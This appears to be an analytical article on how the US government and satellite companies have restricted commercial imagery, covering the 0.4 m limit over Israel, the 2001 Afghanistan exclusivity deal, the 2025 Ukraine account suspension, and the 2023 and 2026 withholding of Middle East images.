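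NOAA attributed the reversal to a change in the market. According to SpaceNews, Brothers told the committee that data that had been hard to find a few years earlier could now be bought through an increasingly global reseller trade. Fradley rejects this explanation because Pléiades images had been on sale since 2012 and Kompsat-3A had been in orbit since 2015. NOAA has a point that a satellite's existence does not make its images easy to buy, and even in 2020 fewer than a third of the sellers it contacted offered them. But the 2018 finding is hard to defend, because UNOSAT had used such images in 2014 and the Oxford team had bought some from American resellers in 2017.

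### The limit today, and its effect on radar

In 2020, the United States kept the amendment and changed only the resolution limit, although the BBC reported that it had dropped the amendment. NOAA promised to publish any further finding in the Federal Register, and none seems to have appeared, so the limit is apparently still 0.4 m.

Foreign satellite images of Israel are again sharper than those American companies may sell. EAMENA's *Endangered Archaeology in Gaza* reports that Airbus's Pléiades Neo satellites have been recording Israel and the Palestinian territories at 0.3 m since 2021, and that NOAA has been unwilling to reconsider the limit. This second delay has less effect than the first. An American company that sells 0.3 m images elsewhere has to coarsen them over Israel, which reduces a car from 90 pixels to about 50. Matt Korda, who studies nuclear programmes at the Federation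 of American Scientists, said in NPR's *The U.S. has special rules for satellites over one country* that there was no longer a huge difference between what he could see of Israel and of the United States.

The limit reduces the detail radar companies can sell more than it does for optical companies. It applies to every kind of sensor, so it stayed in place when the US removed its temporary conditions on radar in 2023. SpaceNews reported that the removal let Umbra sell radar images at 16 cm resolution, where its licence had previously allowed only 25 cm. Umbra still can't sell images of Israel sharper than 40 cm, and each pixel at that resolution covers about six times as much ground as at 16 cm.

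NOAA's 2020 survey counted only optical satellites, but the resulting 0.4 m limit also applies to American radar companies. Some foreign companies were already selling radar images finer than 0.4 m. If any of them sold such images of Israel readily and consistently, the wording of the amendment would seem to allow American companies to match them, but NOAA would first have to find that the images were available.

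Companies also leave a margin around the border. Joe Morrison of Umbra said in Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* that if one corner of an image includes Israel, his company applies the limit to the whole scene, even when the subject is Gaza, Lebanon or Egypt. He saw "absolutely no upside" in testing the rule.

### Which areas count as Israel

The amendment mentions only Israel, although Congress passed it after the Oslo Accords had created the Palestinian Authority. Read literally, it never barred American companies from selling sharp images of Gaza and the West Bank. But the companies have applied the limit to both, and to the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Zerbini and Fradley attribute the inclusion of the Palestinian territories to the US government's refusal to recognise a Palestinian state. The 2020 notice did not settle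 whether the limit covers these areas, because it specifies a resolution but not the territory to which it applies.

For a time, Google Earth showed a French image from November 2013 in which Google left about 175 square km of the West Bank sharp and blurred most of the adjoining Israeli territory. Zerbini and Fradley suggest that Google was following the literal text of the amendment, and perhaps quietly resisting it, but they cite no statement from Google. Since the amendment restricts licensed satellite operators, Google may not have needed to blur a French image.

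### Free maps after 2020

During the fighting of May 2021, Maxar (now Vantor) was selling 0.4 m images of Gaza, including one of the ruins of the Hanadi tower. Google Earth still showed a blurred image from 2016, in which the tower was standing. Google told the BBC that it considered opportunities to update its images but had no plans to announce.

Progress since then has been slow and uneven. Google sharpened its images of Israel but not those of Gaza and parts of the West Bank, and later went back to blurred images across much of Israel without explaining why, according to Middle East Eye's *Google is blurring satellite imagery of Israel*. A few months into the war that began in October 2023, EAMENA counted 12 Google Earth images of Gaza City since 2004, only four of them sharp, compared with 93 sharp images of Sana'a, the capital of Yemen. The old limit may explain why Google rarely updated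 its images of Gaza before 2020, but it can't explain why updates remained rare afterwards. By late 2023, satellite companies were also voluntarily withholding some images of Gaza.

### The security argument

Amnon Harari, who ran Israel's space programmes, objected to the 2020 change, saying it is "always preferable to be seen blurred, rather than precisely". The usual worry that images could be used for targeting applies to Israel too, but no similar rule protects US territory.

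Foreign satellite images weakened this argument, as they did the case for shutter control. Brothers considered the amendment an effective control while NOAA licensed most of the world's imaging satellites. Once Pléiades images were on sale, a hostile government could buy them directly or through an intermediary. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute told NPR that he was sure Hamas wanted such data, and Iran, its ally, has its own imaging satellites. From 2012 to 2020, the limit mainly affected people who relied on free maps or didn't know that foreign images were on sale.

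Al-Shabaka concludes that the amendment serves no security purpose because Israel's own mapping agency also published good images of the territory Israel controls. That goes too far, because a government can choose the date of the images it publishes and blur a base beforehand. A better objection is that the amendment allows American companies to match whatever foreign companies sell. The limit therefore blocks only detail that no foreign company offers, as long as NOAA keeps its finding current. When the finding is out of date, American companies lose sales, and a determined buyer can still get the images from France or South Korea.

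## How governments restrict imagery without a legal order

The US government appears never to have issued a formal shutter-control order, but outside monitors have lost access to images of several wars. In 2001 the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial images of Afghanistan. In late 2023 satellite companies held back images of Gaza, though nobody has shown that an official told them to. In March 2025 Washington suspended Ukrainian users of an image service it pays for. A government can restrict images in these ways without using licensing powers if the companies depend on its business.

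### Buying exclusive rights: Afghanistan in 2001

When the American bombing of Afghanistan began on 7 October 2001, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite with images on sale at a GSD of about 1 m. Its operator, Space Imaging of Colorado, signed an "assured access" contract with the Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), which later became the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). The fullest account of the terms is *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations*, published by AFCEA, an association of military communications and intelligence professionals. Space Imaging promised that it would "not sell, distribute, release, share or provide" the images to anyone else. The contract took effect on 7 October but covered every Ikonos image of the region since 11 September, so it also took existing images off the market.

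NIMA paid $1.9 million a month for exclusive access, according to Patterson's *For Their Eyes Only* (2001). It also paid $20 per square km, with a minimum order of 10,000 square km. That minimum order cost only $200,000 and covered about 1.5 percent of Afghanistan's area, so most of the guaranteed money paid for priority and exclusivity rather than images. FlightGlobal put the price of a single Ikonos image at up to $3,000. At that price, Space Imaging would have had to sell more than 600 images a month to other customers to earn the same $1.9 million.

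The Pentagon had good reason to want the images, because they were unclassified and it could share them with coalition partners and aid organisations without revealing what its spy satellites could do. John Copple, Space Imaging's chairman, told AFCEA that the company had started the talks, and that the two sides had been discussing a volume discount and priority for the agency's orders since August. But neither term required Space Imaging to refuse other customers. A Pentagon spokesman told Patterson that the exclusivity was meant to stop the Taliban from using pictures that news organisations might publish.

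Some journalists suspected another motive because of the timing. In Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*, Christopher Simpson cites a report by the Guardian's Duncan Campbell that the Pentagon decided on the purchase on 10 October and backdated it. News organisations had just tried to buy images of Darunta, where American bombs had reportedly killed many civilians. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay dated the decision to 11 October. Copple's account doesn't rule out an October decision, since talks about a discount in August could have led to an exclusive deal in October. The motive remains unproven, but the contract did stop newsrooms from using Ikonos to check what had happened at Darunta.

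The contract also spared the government a court case. An association of broadcast news directors had promised to challenge shutter control the first time the government used it, and UPI (2001) reported that the government would have found such a ban difficult to defend. UPI described the contract as "checkbook shutter control", Reporters Without Borders called it disguised censorship, and Space Imaging's Washington representative called it "a solid business transaction".

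The purchase worked partly because there were few other sellers. France forbade the French company Spot Image to sell images of Afghanistan, and those images had a resolution of only 10 m anyway. ImageSat, a company partly owned by Israel's state aircraft manufacturer, sold images about two weeks after taking them, and they were somewhat coarser than those from Ikonos. But Nieman Reports noted that ImageSat boasted of similar Pentagon contracts. The American company DigitalGlobe launched a sharper satellite on 18 October, but did not expect to have images ready until early 2002. A government that tried the same thing today would have to pay companies in several countries, and some would probably refuse. It could more easily buy out a single product that competitors can't replace, such as Planet's daily coverage of one region.

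NIMA renewed the contract on 5 November and told UPI that the images would stay unavailable until at least 5 January 2002. In December Patterson reported that the agency's rights were permanent. By late February the contract had expired and Space Imaging was offering the images to anyone, according to Secrecy News' *Office of Strategic Influence May Fold* (2002). The restriction ultimately delayed the release of images of the first raids by about four and a half months.

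SpaceNews reported that a later contract with NIMA guaranteed Space Imaging at least $120 million over three years. That is about $3.3 million a month, well above the exclusivity fee, and NIMA didn't have to stop anyone else from buying.

### Suspending accounts: Ukraine in March 2025

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD), a service that gives approved users access to commercial satellite images the US government has paid for. Ukrainian users had accounts, and Ukraine's armed forces used the images to track Russian troops and assess damage after strikes. Maxar, now called Vantor, supplied images to the service.

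On 5 March 2025, a few days after President Trump and President Zelensky argued publicly in the Oval Office, the CIA director confirmed that the United States had stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Two days later, a spokesperson for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) confirmed that Washington had also "temporarily suspended" Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery, according to AFP's *US halts commercial satellite imagery access for Kyiv* (2025).

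The Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi broke the story in *Maxar Cuts Off Ukraine's Access To Satellite Imagery*, which reported that the State Department had prohibited American companies from supplying satellite data to any Ukrainian user, public or private. Maxar gave a narrower account, telling Arab News that the US government had decided to suspend the Ukrainian accounts in GEGD and that nothing had changed in its other customer programs. DW's *Ukraine updates* (2025) was corrected because an earlier version might have implied that Maxar was blocking all its images. Maxar's account is more convincing because Militarnyi cited no text of a State Department order.

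The US government had therefore cut off some outside users of its own image library, but it had not forbidden Maxar to sell to Ukraine. A Ukrainian ministry or newsroom with its own Maxar contract would probably have kept its access. Maxar also had contracts with dozens of allied and partner nations, and said that each customer decides how to use and share its data. An ally could perhaps have passed images to Kyiv if its contract allowed that. On 6 March, France offered to share its own intelligence.

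These alternatives didn't help people who depended on the free accounts and had no budget to replace them. CyberBoroshno, a Ukrainian online community, told its followers that it had lost the main Maxar service it used. Maxar told users only that it had acted "in response to an administrative request". The users were in a weak position to object because the US government was paying for their access and could stop paying or give the access to someone else.

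Ukrainian users' Maxar accounts began working again on 12 March, five days after the suspension became public and one day after American and Ukrainian officials met in Saudi Arabia, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025). The usual security argument for restricting images hardly applies, because the images showed Russian forces and the users were the people fighting them. The US government used access to the images as a bargaining tool and restored it when the talks went well.

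### Vendors' own decisions: Ukraine in 2022 and Gaza in 2023

Satellite companies were proud of how much they published about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Before the attack in February 2022, commercial images of the Russian build-up helped convince many sceptics that an invasion was coming. Maxar later said that releasing its images had disproved Russia's justification for the war and exposed atrocities. The US government mostly welcomed the releases because the images supported what its own officials were saying.

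The companies were much less open about Gaza. On 19 October 2023 the New York Times published a story with satellite images that showed the positions of Israeli tanks in the north of the territory. Semafor's *Satellite companies are restricting Gaza images* (2023) set out what happened next, based on interviews with subscribers and on images that they supplied:

| Company | What customers could get |
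|---|---|
| Planet, 0.5 m images | Nothing through the company's platform from 22 October |
| Planet, coarser images | Nothing of northern Gaza from 30 October to 1 November, and only occasional images otherwise |
| Planet, images given to newspapers | Images taken on 1 November, published from 3 November |
| Maxar | Images released to news organisations after a significant delay |
| Airbus | No images of Gaza shared |

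Planet also removed some images from its web application and sent others to interested newsrooms through a shared Google Drive folder. In some of the images subscribers showed Semafor, the land around Gaza was sharp, but large blocks of solid colour covered the strip. Planet told some subscribers that it might modify archive images during active conflicts. Its spokesperson told Semafor that images had to pass quality thresholds and that the company's procedures were "not in any way specific to this region or event". That explanation is hard to reconcile with solid blocks over one territory, because cloud or a faulty sensor wouldn't normally follow a border.

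The 0.4 m resolution limit on American companies' images of Israel doesn't explain the gaps either, because all the missing Planet images were coarser than 0.4 m and the limit doesn't apply to Airbus.

Nobody has published evidence that the US government asked for the restrictions. One person told Semafor that American security officials had been concerned about the detail in stories such as the one about the tanks, and the Pentagon did not respond to a request for comment. Others with knowledge of the companies said several were unsure how much to release. The companies wanted to help newsrooms but also to stay on good terms with the federal government, a major client, so it is quite possible that they restricted imagery without being asked.

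There is a respectable case for the companies' restrictions, because Hamas could have used images of Israeli tanks in the New York Times to target the soldiers inside. Newspapers sometimes withhold troop positions, and a satellite company can reasonably do the same. A two-day delay would have removed much of this danger. Removing whole areas from the platform is harder to justify, because it also hid destroyed buildings and other damage that an enemy could not use in an attack. The contrast with Ukraine, where the images exposed the forces of an American adversary rather than those of an ally, suggests that the companies considered whose forces were exposed.

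Monitors could still use free images from Europe's Copernicus satellites. The New York Times used them that same week to analyse Israeli troop movements, although the images are too coarse to show a single tank reliably. Planet and Vantor faced the same choice in 2026 over images of the Iran war.

### How much vendors depend on governments

Planet and BlackSky are publicly traded and have to report where their revenue comes from. Very little comes from the kind of customer that includes newsrooms.

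| Company and period | All governments | US government | Commercial and other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackSky, 2024 | 97% | 60% | 3% |
| BlackSky, 2025 | 97% | 43% | 3% |
| Planet, February–April 2025 | 80% | not reported | 20% |
| Planet, February–April 2026 | 82% | not reported | 18% |

The BlackSky figures come from its annual filing, as reproduced by edgar.tools. The Planet figures are derived from Planet Labs' *Quarterly Report (Form 10-Q)* (2026), which combines revenue from American and foreign governments. North American customers of every kind provided 39 percent of Planet's revenue in the 2026 quarter, so the US government's share must have been lower. Defense and intelligence customers alone provided 65 percent, up from 55 percent a year earlier.

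Vantor is privately held and doesn't publish comparable figures, but it has the largest share of the main American contract for commercial images. A staffer told Defense One (2025) that a 30 percent cut to that contract, if spread evenly, could be "catastrophic" for the company.

The contract belongs to the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which operates American spy satellites and also buys most commercial images for the military and the intelligence agencies. The NRO awarded it in fiscal year 2022 to Vantor, Planet and BlackSky, according to *National Security Space* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor. The contract is worth up to $4 billion. The NRO's budget is classified, but the agency told GAO that between $200 million and $300 million a year had been available on average for images under this contract, and $438 million in the highest year. The five-year base period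 should end around 2027, followed by five one-year options that let the government decide each year whether to keep buying.

In 2025 the NRO warned imagery companies to expect up to 30 percent less spending on images in fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *US cuts to commercial space imagery could endanger long-term health of industry* (2025). On 16 June six companies asked Congress to reverse the cuts. Their letter, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Commercial ISR satellite operators petition Congress to reverse NRO cuts* (2025), objected that the budget request also removed all funding for a programme to buy commercial radar images. Congress approved funding for the main contract, but BlackSky still faced some uncertainty about government spending in February 2026, according to Via Satellite's *BlackSky’s Growth Contracts in 2025 for Second Year* (2026).

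BlackSky's revenue from the US government fell by a quarter in 2025, from $61.3 million to $45.8 million. The proposed cut for fiscal 2026 can't explain most of that drop, since that fiscal year began only in October 2025. BlackSky's total revenue still grew slightly because sales to foreign governments rose by about half. The company now depends less on the US government, but no less on governments overall. Three foreign customers, each in a different country, provided 46 percent of its revenue in 2025, and any one of them could presumably put pressure on it.

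No public evidence shows that an official has threatened to cancel a contract over images given to the press, but companies have a financial reason to withhold such images even without a threat. A company that withholds images from newsrooms risks a small part of its commercial revenue, which at BlackSky is about 3 percent of total revenue. If it offends a large government customer, it could lose ten times as much. Planet tells investors that government customers have broad discretion to terminate, modify or suspend its contracts. It also warns that some governments will probably object to the images it collects and could persuade regulators to curtail its operations. Its examples of sensitive work include images of missile silos and human rights abuses.

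The same dependence limits how much pressure a government can put on companies. The US government wants American satellite companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, and customers abroad may go elsewhere if they think Washington can cut them off. The suspension in March 2025 gave foreign ministries a new reason to prefer a French supplier to an American one. The government can also show commercial images to allies and the public, but the images are less useful for this if people suspect that companies release only what suits the government.

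### Why nobody can appeal

A formal shutter-control order is difficult to contest, but it creates a document that Congress can later request. A government may never create such a document if it buys the images, suspends an account or leaves a company to decide for itself whether to withhold imagery.

In 2001 a reporter could learn the price and length of the contract only if NIMA or Space Imaging chose to disclose them. NIMA refused to say how much it had paid in the first month. Because the contract ran from month to month, its end date kept moving, and journalists couldn't tell whether the loss of imagery was temporary or permanent. In March 2025 the government called the suspension temporary but gave no date for lifting it. Subscribers had to work out the Gaza restrictions by comparing what they could download with what they had been able to download before.

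A newsroom that is refused imagery could not bring a First Amendment claim against the company simply for refusing a sale, because the amendment restrains the government. Officials may not, however, coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf, as the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Such coercion is hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, the Court threw out a complaint about social media companies because the plaintiffs could not trace the companies' decisions to pressure from officials. A newsroom that had lost access to images of Gaza would have had the same problem, since it had no order, letter or named official to put before a judge.

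## The withholding of Middle East imagery in 2026

In the first week of the Iran war, which began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, newsrooms could use satellite images to follow the fighting almost as it happened. On 2 March, before the Pentagon had given details of the attack, CNN published an image of a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had just killed six American service members. A day later the New York Times published a first survey of damage to US military sites around the Gulf. Much of the imagery in these stories came from Planet, according to Columbia Journalism Review. On 6 March Planet began to delay its images of the region, and on 4 April it stopped releasing most of them.

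### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

The first restriction was Planet's 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. AFP reported that the delay did not apply to Iran itself. Planet did not say whether US officials had requested it. The company had previously delayed images of Gaza by 30 days.

On 9 March Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and to nearby allied bases. Columbia Journalism Review gives the date as 11 March, but a Reuters report carried by Arab News, *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026), said customers were told on the 9th. Planet wrote to customers of "genuine concerns of use of Planet data over Iran", according to CBS News. The company said it had consulted experts inside and outside government, and a spokesperson called the delay an independent decision. But *Nowhere to hide* (2026),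 in the trade publication Breaking Defense, cites three industry sources who said US officials had quietly urged companies to limit public access. Both accounts could be true, because a company that earns most of its revenue from governments may choose to follow an informal request.

On 4 April Planet replaced the delay with an indefinite hold. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported that the hold covered images taken since 9 March and that Planet expected it to last until the conflict ended. This time Planet attributed the restriction to the US government, telling customers by email that Washington had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery" in a designated area of interest, the mapped zone to which a restriction applies.

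| Date in 2026 | Area | What Planet's customers could get |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, without Iran | New images after 96 hours |
| 9 March | All of Iran, nearby allied bases, Gulf states, existing conflict zones | New images after 14 days |
| 4 April | Iran, Gulf states and other conflict zones in the region | Nothing taken since 9 March, except images Planet chose to release |
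| Early July | Iran | Images taken since 9 March, available again |
| By 11 November | Middle East | Partly restored access |

The start date of the hold is hard to explain as protection against attack. Under the 14-day delay, images taken up to about 21 March should have been available by 4 April. Planet therefore seems to have withdrawn nearly two weeks of images that it had considered old enough to release.

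Customers could still request particular images under what Planet called "managed distribution". TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reported that Planet would decide case by case, releasing images that were mission-critical or in the public interest. This could help a newsroom that already knew where a bomb had fallen, but it was little help in finding unreported strikes, which requires searching many images of many places. The newsroom also had to let a vendor with large military contracts judge whether its request served the public.

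The US government requested the restrictions instead of issuing a shutter-control directive, so no cabinet secretary had to take responsibility for the decision, and the rule that limits should cover the smallest area for the shortest time did not apply. Planet would not say how far the restrictions reached, so BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* estimated the area from what was still accessible on the company's portal. Columbia Journalism Review asked eight government bodies, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council, about the request, and none explained it.

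### What other companies did

Vantor told Reuters that the US government had not contacted it. This is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that Washington had made its request to all providers, unless officials saw no need to ask a company that had already imposed limits. Vantor said its own policy was years old. The policy lets it restrict who can order new images or buy existing images of areas where US and allied forces are "actively operating" or that adversaries are actively targeting. AFP reported that Vantor had never released images of US or allied bases.

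In early March, Vantor was still publicising pictures of Iran rebuilding nuclear and missile sites. An executive wrote that wide access to images makes the truth about events "much harder to obscure". Within days the company stopped its occasional releases of images from the Gulf. Most of the images it had given to the wider press showed damage to Iranian sites, so the public could learn more from Vantor about US attacks on Iran than about Iranian attacks on American bases.

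Satellogic had also released images at the start of the war. *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* (Werner, 2026) included one that showed collapsed buildings in Ayatollah Ali Khamenei's compound in Tehran on 28 February. The company did not answer Columbia Journalism Review's questions about its later policy. Neither did ICEYE or Capella Space, an American radar company, and BlackSky declined to comment. It is therefore unclear whether they agreed to Washington's request, but customers' experience suggests that Planet was not the only company to restrict its images. Ollie Ballinger, an open-source researcher, had been able to buy sharp images of the Middle East from several American companies, but in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), a New York Times opinion video, he described "a blackout"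 for much of the year.

Airbus kept selling imagery, and American news organisations continued to get its images of bomb damage in Iran and the surrounding countries. The company refused to tell Breaking Defense whether it was delaying the images or reducing their detail.

### What the July images showed

Planet reopened its archive of Iran in the first days of July, releasing about 250,000 high-resolution images taken since 9 March, according to Israel National News. Planet restored access to images of nearly 800 places, according to InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026), which summarises the BBC's analysis. Israel National News probably misread this figure when it reported that the images revealed damage at nearly 800 military sites. The BBC examined only two areas, around Bushehr and Isfahan.

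At Bushehr, it found wrecked aircraft, sunken ships and runway craters, some of which Iranian crews had already filled. In some areas that online maps mark as military, almost no buildings were left. At one air base near Isfahan, at least 60 facilities appeared heavily damaged. Jeremy Binnie of Janes, a defence intelligence company, told the BBC that the damage was consistent with what the Americans and Israelis had reported about their campaign. The imagery withheld for three months therefore largely supported Washington's account.

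The new images also provided evidence about Iran's nuclear programme. Analysts had seen fresh damage at the Natanz enrichment complex in images from early March, before the restrictions took hold, according to Al Jazeera's *Satellite images show destruction of the US-Israel war on Iran*. After that, they had few American images to show what Iran did next. When access reopened, CNN found repair work at a suspected nuclear site, as reported in Laymans Media's *Satellite images show repair work at suspected Iranian nuclear and military site*. Experts told CNN that the work could violate Iran's agreement with Washington if that agreement covered the facility. CNN saw no comparable rebuilding at the major nuclear sites, including Isfahan. The images cannot show what happens inside a repaired building, so they do not settle whether Iran violated the agreement, but outside monitors could not have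 raised the question without them.

### What remained restricted from July to December

The July reopening did not restore normal access. Later that month the fighting resumed, and an Iranian attack on Muwaffaq Salti, an air base in Jordan used by US forces, killed four American soldiers. The New York Times published a satellite image of a destroyed hangar there, but it cited Iranian images for damage to at least 20 structures, according to The Jerusalem Post. The newspaper probably would not have relied on Iranian images if it could have obtained recent ones from an American company.

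At the end of August, Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) reported that the limits were still hampering coverage of Iran and Gaza. Some images of the Gulf were released. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, used a Planet picture of a Saudi airport on 18 September, distributed by Reuters. One picture can't show that imagery of the whole Gulf was available, since Planet could have made an exception.

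The best evidence for the autumn is Ballinger and Toombs's video of 11 November. Ballinger mapped the areas where he found access restricted, which included Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as the Gulf, although US forces are not officially stationed in all of these places. Planet had restored part of its Middle East imagery by the time the video was ready, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). That article came out on 29 November but retells the video, so it is not separate evidence that the same limits were in force at the end of the month.

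In early December, anyone with a Planet account could probably study imagery of the spring bombing of Iran. The press had apparently obtained Planet's images from the beginning of July and used them to examine a shipyard on the Caspian Sea. It is likely that imagery of the Gulf was only partly available and that imagery of Gaza and southern Lebanon was still restricted in some way. Planet has not published a map of the remaining limits, and nobody outside the company seems to know whether they are delays that end automatically or an open-ended hold.

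### What monitors lost

Newsrooms investigating the Minab school strike had satellite images within days, while the Pentagon was still disputing their findings. The missile hit on 28 February, and Planet's first delay, imposed a week later, did not apply to Iran. Under a 14-day delay, the newsrooms would have waited until mid-March. If the missile had struck in the last week of March, the images would still have been under the 14-day delay when the indefinite hold began on 4 April, and most outside investigators would have waited until July.

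Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told Columbia Journalism Review that images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, "when narratives are still contested". A correction made months later can still reach historians or a court, but it comes too late to affect what the public believes during the war.

Evidence from the ground was also disappearing. Iran had cut most of its people off from the internet, and Gulf governments were detaining people in connection with images of drone attacks. Jake Godin of Bellingcat belongs to an informal group that works out where and when war footage was filmed. Such groups often check photographs from the ground against satellite images, and they lost much of both at the same time (Michigan Public, 2026). Planet announced its indefinite hold the day after a plane went down in the war, when Godin's group had a new event to verify.

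Planet's daily coverage had also helped reporters find stories without a tip. Logan Williams, also of Bellingcat, used it to follow ships that smuggled stolen grain and hid or falsified their positions on tracking systems. Several reporters told Columbia Journalism Review about stories they would have pursued if the imagery had been available, including some about damage to American equipment.

The restrictions on images of southern Lebanon and Gaza affected work that had little to do with Iran. Airwars, a London group that records civilian harm, had used Planet images to identify the Israeli vehicles probably responsible for the attack that killed the Reuters journalist Issam Abdallah on the Lebanese border in 2023. Ballinger's video describes a tool, also developed in 2023, that monitors destruction in Gaza by combining free European images with sharper American ones. The European images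 can show that a building has probably been destroyed, but researchers need the sharper ones to judge what sort of building it was and what weapon destroyed it. Investigators of possible war crimes need both facts, because the legality of an attack depends partly on what the target was.

### How they worked without the images

Many researchers turned to foreign vendors. Airbus charged in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image, and others bought through resellers in Germany, South Korea and Australia. Airbus images filled the gap left by Planet in at least one comparison. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Wall Street Journal had a Planet image from March of two tunnel entrances and a damaged access road at a reported missile base near Kangavar in western Iran. An Airbus image from some weeks later showed freshly dug entrances and a paved road. But buyers have to know where to look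 before ordering a single scene, and searching a whole country at a few hundred dollars per scene soon becomes expensive.

Free imagery from European satellites was detailed enough to show large features. The New York Times used it to show how many towns Israel had destroyed in southern Lebanon. Bloomberg and others found tankers that were probably loading off Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and on 8 May Reuters identified a suspected oil spill nearby that covered dozens of square kilometres. Bellingcat used a tool that detects damage from changes in Sentinel-1 radar echoes. For New Lines Magazine, Chris Osieck and colleagues investigated Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran by modelling the smoke plumes and wind from weather-satellite data, then combining the results with social media footage.

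Using these methods, BBC Verify had identified damage at more than 50 Iranian military bases by 12 June, three weeks before Planet reopened its archive, according to BBC News Mundo's *Imágenes satelitales muestran que más de 50 bases iraníes han sufrido los* (2026). But the methods took more time and skill than opening a daily image, which puts small organisations at a disadvantage.

### The Washington Post's study of US bases

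The best-known investigation of the hold period relied on satellite images released by Iranian state-affiliated media, which showed strikes on US bases and other sites around the Gulf. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how Washington Post reporters identified the places shown in 128 of these images and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2. The reporters also laid the Iranian images over the most recent sharp images they had from Planet. In older Planet images, they found ten damaged or destroyed structures that did not appear in the Iranian images.

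The study appeared in early May and counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites. The targets included hangars, barracks, fuel depots, aircraft, and radar and air defense equipment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which reprinted the article. The total was far higher than the US government had acknowledged. BBC Verify also found more damage than officials had admitted, and counted 20 damaged US sites, according to Graphic Online's *Iran attacks damage 20 US military sites since start of war*.

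The reporters' count started from Iranian propaganda images, but the check against Sentinel-2 is strong evidence that these were not wholesale fakes, because Iran has no control over the European archive. The check is weaker for small objects. A hangar 50 metres long and 30 metres wide covers 15 of Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels, so a burnt roof will usually show. A radar dish covers about one pixel or less, so the reporters had to rely more on Iran's picture.

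Iran also chose what to publish, and it had an incentive to show its hits and leave out its misses. The study therefore gives a reasonable minimum for the damage, but it doesn't show how accurate Iran's missiles and drones were or measure human losses. Commanders had moved most personnel out of range at the start of the war, according to the Daily Herald's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported*. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that with Planet's newer images the team could have been more precise and fully confident that Iran's pictures were real. The damage became public despite the hold, but the hold gave an enemy government some influence over what American readers learned about it.

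### Did the restrictions protect troops?

Satellite images can help an attacker after a strike as well as before it. When Iranian missiles struck al-Asad air base in Iraq in January 2020, commentators used Planet images to assess the damage the same day, and Iran's commanders could read their assessments.

Officials in the Trump administration and members of Congress suspected that Iran had used commercial images to select targets in 2026. Some space specialists told Reuters that Iran could be getting such images through America's adversaries, and Planet's note in March referred to concerns about the use of its data. Nobody has publicly identified a case of this, and Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American vendor. The lack of public proof does not rule it out, because an intelligence agency that knew of such a case might well keep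 it secret.

The evidence that Iran had other suppliers is much better. Several news organisations reported that it received targeting data from Russia and images from China. On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for providing Iran with satellite imagery. The Financial Times found that one of them had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. The pictures that the Post used also show that Iran could assess its own strikes, and Hill said that Iran's own targeting was "quite good".

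Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepts that vendors should not help an enemy target attacks. He argues that Planet's earlier rule was sufficient, because "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem". This is true of anything that moves, but if a radar takes months to repair, a three-week-old picture could still show Iran where the air defenses have a gap. That would be a reason to hold images of particular bases for longer, but not to withhold images of Iranian towns, and it is even harder to apply to Gaza.

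Lair guesses that the real motive was embarrassment over what the images had revealed. The breadth of the restrictions gives this some support, as does their timing, since the first delay came days after the stories about Port Shuaiba and the other bases. But Planet's first delay left out Iran, where the most embarrassing event of the war had just taken place, and many of the images released in July supported the American account. Officials may have had both motives, or may have asked for a wide area because that was easier than carefully drawing a smaller one.

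### The substitution objection

Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Office of Space Commerce, doubts that the restrictions worked. In Ballinger and Toombs's video, he said that after American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. If he is right, Iran could still buy the images it needed, but journalists and aid groups who depended on American vendors could not. American companies would also lose customers to these competitors.

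The clearest example is the Chinese company MizarVision. It supplied the newspaper Global Times with detailed pictures of the American build-up in the Middle East, which the paper published on 30 January, a month before the war. In early April, when Planet's 14-day delay had been in force for almost four weeks, MizarVision was still posting images of US forces on Chinese social media and marketing them on its website.

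The best reply is that a partial restriction can still be useful. Images from other suppliers may arrive later, cost more or cover the wrong day, and no other vendor matches Planet's daily coverage. MizarVision uses AI to analyse satellite images from open sources, some of which may have come from Western companies. If so, Planet's hold could have reduced the images available to it. The US government can also put pressure on other suppliers. Kelevitch points out that foreign suppliers give way to American requests too, and the European Union did delay some of its images after such a request. The sanctions on Chinese companies served the same purpose.

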